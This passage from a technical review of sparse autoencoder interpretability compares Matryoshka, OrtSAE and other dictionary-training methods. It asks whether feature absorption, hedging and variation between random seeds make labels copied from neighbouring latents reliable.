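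Liu and Deng also measure how strongly each decoder column affects the next layer's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, and they warn that splitting can hide a latent's role from tests like this. If two latents each supply half of a direction, each gets half the score and both may fall below the threshold. This happens when the latents fire together and add up to the original direction. If they fire on separate inputs, each must supply the shared direction by itself, so each score should fall much less. In the earlier example with three kinds of input, each latent's column would keep 89% of the score along the shared direction.

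## Whether a different dictionary gives more reliable neighbours

Splitting and absorption come from how researchers train dictionaries, so a different training method might produce neighbours whose labels are safer to copy. Several methods reduce absorption, and some also change which latents are close together. Experiments on these methods measured absorption, reconstruction and agreement between training runs. None scored labels copied from a neighbouring latent, so any effect on those labels is inferred.

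### Matryoshka dictionaries

A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest uses only the first few latents, the next uses those and some more, and the largest uses them all. Training minimises the sum of their reconstruction errors:

$$\sum_{m\in M}\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $M$ is the list of sizes. The early latents have to reconstruct the input without help from the later ones, so they tend to represent general features.

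The earlier example with a parent $\mathbf{p}$ and a child $\mathbf{c}$ shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smaller of two nested dictionaries contains the parent's latent but not the child's. On the input $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, a clean parent latent reconstructs $\mathbf{p}$ and leaves the smaller dictionary with a squared error of 1. If the child's latent has absorbed the parent, the parent's latent does not fire and the error is 2, so absorption adds 1 to the loss. Even if an L1 penalty applies to both dictionaries, absorption lowers the penalty by only $1.59\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.01$, the increase in error is over 60 times that reduction.

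This protection works only if some nested dictionary contains the parent's latent without the child's. If the sizes are fixed and both latents are in the same group, every dictionary contains either both or neither, so training still favours absorption. In its main experiment, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* used five fixed sizes from 2,048 to 65,536. The last group has 34,816 latents, more than half the total, and the loss does nothing to prevent them from absorbing one another. Drawing the sizes at random during training would put most pairs in different groups some of the time, but fixed sizes scored slightly better.

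The paper also gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. A standard dictionary of 300 latents had one that fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the latent for female words no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but also a general latent for female words without such gaps.

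On Gemma, with an average of 40 latents active per token, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption score of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It also needed an average of one latent per first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. However, it explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. The absolute scores come from SAEBench and depend on its settings, but it is hard to attribute a tenfold difference to the settings.

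Neighbour labels improve mainly for the general latents, which have fewer gaps. The child's latent gains less. Conditional co-activation can now find its parent, but decoder cosine becomes less useful for this, and the parent's label is still much too broad for the child.

### Pushing decoder columns apart

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, tried to prevent absorption by penalising similar decoder columns directly. At each training step, their method divides the latents at random into $K$ chunks $C_1,\dots,C_K$ and adds a multiple of the following penalty to the usual loss:

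$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i\in C_k}\Big(\max_{j\in C_k,\,j\neq i}\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)\Big)^2 .$$

Each latent is penalised for its similarity to its nearest neighbour in the same chunk. With 65,536 latents in eight chunks, a latent's nearest neighbour overall is in its chunk at about one step in eight. Dividing the latents into chunks avoids comparing every pair at each step.

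Korznikov and colleagues compared four designs on layer 20 of both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with 70 latents active per token. The table shows the cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour, averaged over the dictionary.

| Model and design | Absorption | Variance explained | Nearest-neighbour cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ReLU | 0.371 | 78.4% | 0.549 |
| Gemma, BatchTopK | 0.220 | 84.3% | 0.354 |
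| Gemma, Matryoshka | 0.015 | 81.1% | 0.148 |
| Gemma, OrtSAE | 0.095 | 83.6% | 0.112 |
| Llama, ReLU | 0.490 | 70.4% | 0.517 |
| Llama, BatchTopK | 0.148 | 76.9% | 0.327 |
| Llama, Matryoshka | 0.022 | 72.2% | 0.149 |
| Llama, OrtSAE | 0.070 | 76.2% | 0.107 |

OrtSAE had less than half the absorption of BatchTopK in both models and gave up less than one percentage point of variance. Matryoshka had much less absorption still, but lost three to five points. OrtSAE also increased training time by only 4–11%, depending on the version. (The same comparison puts Matryoshka's extra time at 15%, far below the 50% in the Matryoshka paper.)

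Korznikov and colleagues' main result is that OrtSAE reduces absorption by 65% on layer 12 of Gemma, a drop of 0.17, which implies a score of about 0.09. However, when they varied the number of chunks, apparently on the same layer and at the same sparsity, they reported scores of 0.15 to 0.20. The reductions of 57% and 53% on layer 20 are probably a better guide to how much OrtSAE reduces absorption.

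The penalty's success on first letters is a little surprising, because the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma usually had a cosine of only 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe for the letter, and squaring numbers that small leaves almost nothing to penalise. Matryoshka also had less absorption than OrtSAE, though its neighbours were slightly closer. So a low decoder cosine doesn't guarantee low absorption, and someone choosing a dictionary should look at both.

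The penalty also removes the information that a decoder search relies on. If 65,536 decoder columns pointed in random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, each latent's nearest neighbour would have a cosine of about 0.09 on average. OrtSAE's average is 0.112, so the neighbour a search returns will often be hardly closer than one found among random directions. Some of these small cosines may reflect a shared topic, but nobody has tested how often.

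For Geneformer, Kendiukhov drew a co-activation graph in place of his decoder maps, and each module formed a distinct community in it. But the latents with few database annotations were concentrated in the centre, between the communities, so even in this graph the latents that most needed a label had the least distinctive neighbourhoods.

*OrtSAE* gives examples of what the separated latents represent. One BatchTopK latent fires only on the word "Queen", and its decoder column is close to a combination of two OrtSAE columns, one for the word "Queen" and one for titles and royalty. Similarly, the column of a latent for "jaw" is close to a combination of columns for "jaw", for the mouth and for the letters "aw". If the general latents also fire on "Queen" and "jaw", co-activation could link them to the specific ones. But the examples compare only decoder columns, and Korznikov and colleagues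 selected cases where the combination fitted well.

*MetaSAEs* (2026) adds a second autoencoder to training, similar to the one Leask and colleagues used to break down decoder columns. It penalises latents whose columns this small second dictionary can rebuild from a few parts. OrtSAE applies the same separation to every pair of latents, while this penalty targets directions that help the second dictionary rebuild many latents' columns. Two latents that resemble each other but share nothing with the rest might therefore stay close together. For latents on a common topic, the penalty should weaken decoder neighbourhoods for much the same reason as OrtSAE does.

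### Feature hedging

Training a smaller dictionary can reduce absorption because fewer narrow latents are available to absorb broader features. But a dictionary with too few latents to represent correlated features separately mixes them in a single latent. *Feature Hedging* calls this hedging, because the latent reconstructs several features imperfectly instead of one feature well.

We can see why by giving the earlier toy model only one latent. The parent appears alone in 20% of inputs and with its child in 5%. Suppose the latent's direction is $\cos\theta\,\mathbf{p}+\sin\theta\,\mathbf{c}$. With the best activation on each input, the squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ on $\mathbf{p}$ and $1-\sin 2\theta$ on $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, so the average is

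$$0.20\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1-\sin 2\theta).$$

A small tilt towards $\mathbf{c}$ barely increases the first term but clearly reduces the second. The minimum is at a tilt of about 13 degrees, where the latent has 0.24 units of $\mathbf{c}$ for each unit of $\mathbf{p}$. *Feature Hedging* trained an autoencoder at these rates and found a ratio of about a quarter in both the encoder and the decoder. Absorption, by contrast, changes the parent's encoder but not its decoder.

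In this case the tilt doesn't affect which inputs the latent fires on, because the child never appears without its parent. It matters more when two features are correlated but can each appear alone. In another of the paper's toy models, the first feature is present in 25% of inputs, and the second is present without it in another 7.5%. If the latent fired on all of these inputs, the first feature's label would have a coverage of 0.77. Hedging can therefore lower a label's coverage by adding unrelated firings, whereas absorption lowers its precision by leaving gaps in the latent's firings. The added firings are easier to find than the gaps because they appear among the latent's own activations.

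A strong enough L1 penalty prevented this kind of hedging by penalising the extra firings, except when the child always fired with its parent. Features that tend to exclude each other also cause hedging, but the latent then picks up a negative amount of the second feature.

*Feature Hedging* tested for hedging in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B by adding 64 latents to a copy of each trained dictionary, then training the original and the copy further on the same text. It measured how much more the old decoder columns had changed along the new latents' directions than along random ones. If an old latent had been representing a new latent's feature in its absence, its decoder column should lose the new latent's direction. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present with 65,536.

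In one case, the new latent fired on links to CSS files. The old latent that had lost the most of its direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that appears in such links. Before the new latent existed, a decoder search could have placed the "rel" latent closer to other CSS latents than its own feature justified.

Matryoshka dictionaries are prone to hedging because their inner dictionaries are small. The loss for an inner dictionary with only the parent's latent would favour the same error-reducing tilt as in the one-latent example. If the child's latent in the outer dictionary kept the direction $\mathbf{c}$, its cosine with the parent would be 0.23, compared with 0.71 after full absorption and 0 in a clean dictionary. Using a Matryoshka dictionary to reduce absorption can therefore introduce a smaller distortion in the same neighbourhood.

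*Feature Hedging* proposes giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. Absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent's encoder and hedging adds it, so the two can cancel at the right weight. In a toy model with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma, weighting each dictionary at about 0.75 times the next larger one produced the best results on several tests and kept the absorption score low. One measure of how well a dictionary isolates concepts improved at higher weights, and the paper couldn't explain why. The right weight differs between features, so a single setting can't remove both problems for every feature.

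### Training again with a different seed

Every neighbourhood also depends partly on chance, because training starts from random weights and a different random seed can produce different latents from the same data. To measure this difference, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M, with the same text in the same order. They paired latents between the dictionaries to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same counterpart both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

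Only 42% of the latents were shared. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Comparing more dictionaries increased the share of latents with a counterpart only slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

If a Llama latent's ten neighbours were typical, only three would have a close counterpart after retraining. A weighted vote among the neighbours could then produce a different label, even if the latent itself hadn't changed. Paulo and Belrose didn't test this, and close neighbours may be more stable than the average latent.

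A latent found in only one dictionary can still be meaningful. One such latent had the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which scored 0.865 on detection. Its counterpart in another dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and a vague label about characters inside longer words. On average, though, labels scored higher for latents shared by more dictionaries.

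Reducing absorption may not make dictionaries more reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained from different seeds overlapped less when more latents were active per token, even though absorption usually falls as more latents are active. They take this as a sign that absorption isn't the main cause of the disagreement. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will recur across runs. The older ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty overlapped more between seeds than TopK ones, although they had the most absorption in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison.

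Agreement between public dictionaries can be misleading too. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every Gemma Scope dictionary had started from the same random seed. Two of them may therefore agree more than independently trained dictionaries would.

Pairing latents one to one is also a problem, because a latent in one dictionary may correspond to several in another. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) instead allows each latent to be divided among several counterparts. It weights latents by their mean squared activation and uses optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. In the toy model of absorption, the parent's latent loses 50 of its 250 inputs. If we consider only the parent and child latents of the clean and absorbing dictionaries, this method assigns 20% of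 the clean parent latent to the absorbing latent and 80% to the remaining parent latent. In a full dictionary, thousands of other latents can also receive shares, so the result is harder to interpret.

### Crowded neighbourhoods

If retraining changes many latents, it would help to know which ones are likely to survive. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a single dictionary is enough to predict this. They trained TopK dictionaries of 8,192 latents on Pythia 70M, with three seeds for each of three sparsity settings. A latent counted as stable if the dictionaries from both other seeds had a decoder column with cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own, and unstable if neither did. They excluded latents with a match in only one.

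For each latent, they calculated "neighbour crowding", the average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They found that more crowded latents tended to be more stable. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in where each direction ends up. With 64 latents active per token, a randomly chosen stable latent was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time. Firing frequency was a much weaker predictor of stability, at 61%. Crowding and five other statistics together reached 87%.

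Both crowding and stability depend on decoder cosines, so the relation could have been an artefact of this shared geometry. To check, Lim and colleagues rotated the other dictionary at random, which preserves all the angles within it but destroys its correspondence with the first. Crowding then predicted stability no better than chance. The relation also held in GPT-2 Small, though less strongly, at 70%. In Pythia with 256 active latents, only 3.4% of latents were stable, and all six statistics together reached only 71%.

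It would be easy to conclude that neighbour labels are safest in crowded regions, where the neighbours are close and the latents tend to recur. However, another of their checks points against this. For each stable latent, they calculated the correlation between its activations and those of other latents:

| Compared with | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Its best match in another dictionary | 0.90 |
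| Its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary | At most 0.03 |
| A random latent that fires about as often | At most 0.03 |

By this measure, the nearest neighbour predicted when a latent fires about as poorly as a random latent did. This is close to a direct test of neighbour labels, although it involved no labels. If both latents fire at constant strength on about 0.8% of tokens, the average for this dictionary, and the neighbour's label describes exactly when the neighbour fires, then a correlation of 0.03 gives the label a precision and coverage of about 0.04 each on the first latent. A broader label for the topic they share could have much higher coverage, but its precision would still be low.

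The result also supports the earlier suspicion that studies matching latents across dictionaries overstate how well neighbours agree. Copied labels did much better in Li, Guo and colleagues' test on Llama, but that test didn't use the latents' actual activations.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that better reconstruction can't rule out a mismatch between how similar two latents' decoder directions are and how often the latents fire together. Even if the dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, two latents can have a decoder cosine of 1 and never fire together, or a cosine of 0 and always fire together.

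The median in the crowding study can hide a minority of neighbours that do fire together, and the correlations cover only stable latents in small TopK dictionaries. All the seeds used the same text in the same order, which probably made their latents easier to match. The study also excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, which are the most likely to get a neighbour label. Lim and colleagues didn't test OrtSAE or Matryoshka dictionaries. An orthogonality penalty is designed to reduce crowding, so crowding might predict much less in dictionaries trained with one.

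Someone who already has a labelled dictionary for the same layer could instead copy labels from matching latents in it. Paulo and Belrose found that shared latents tend to have similar labels in both dictionaries. For example, two matching latents with a cosine similarity of 0.97 both had labels about adverbs of frequency, such as "often". This works only for latents with a close match, so about 70% of latents in their Llama dictionaries would be left without a label.
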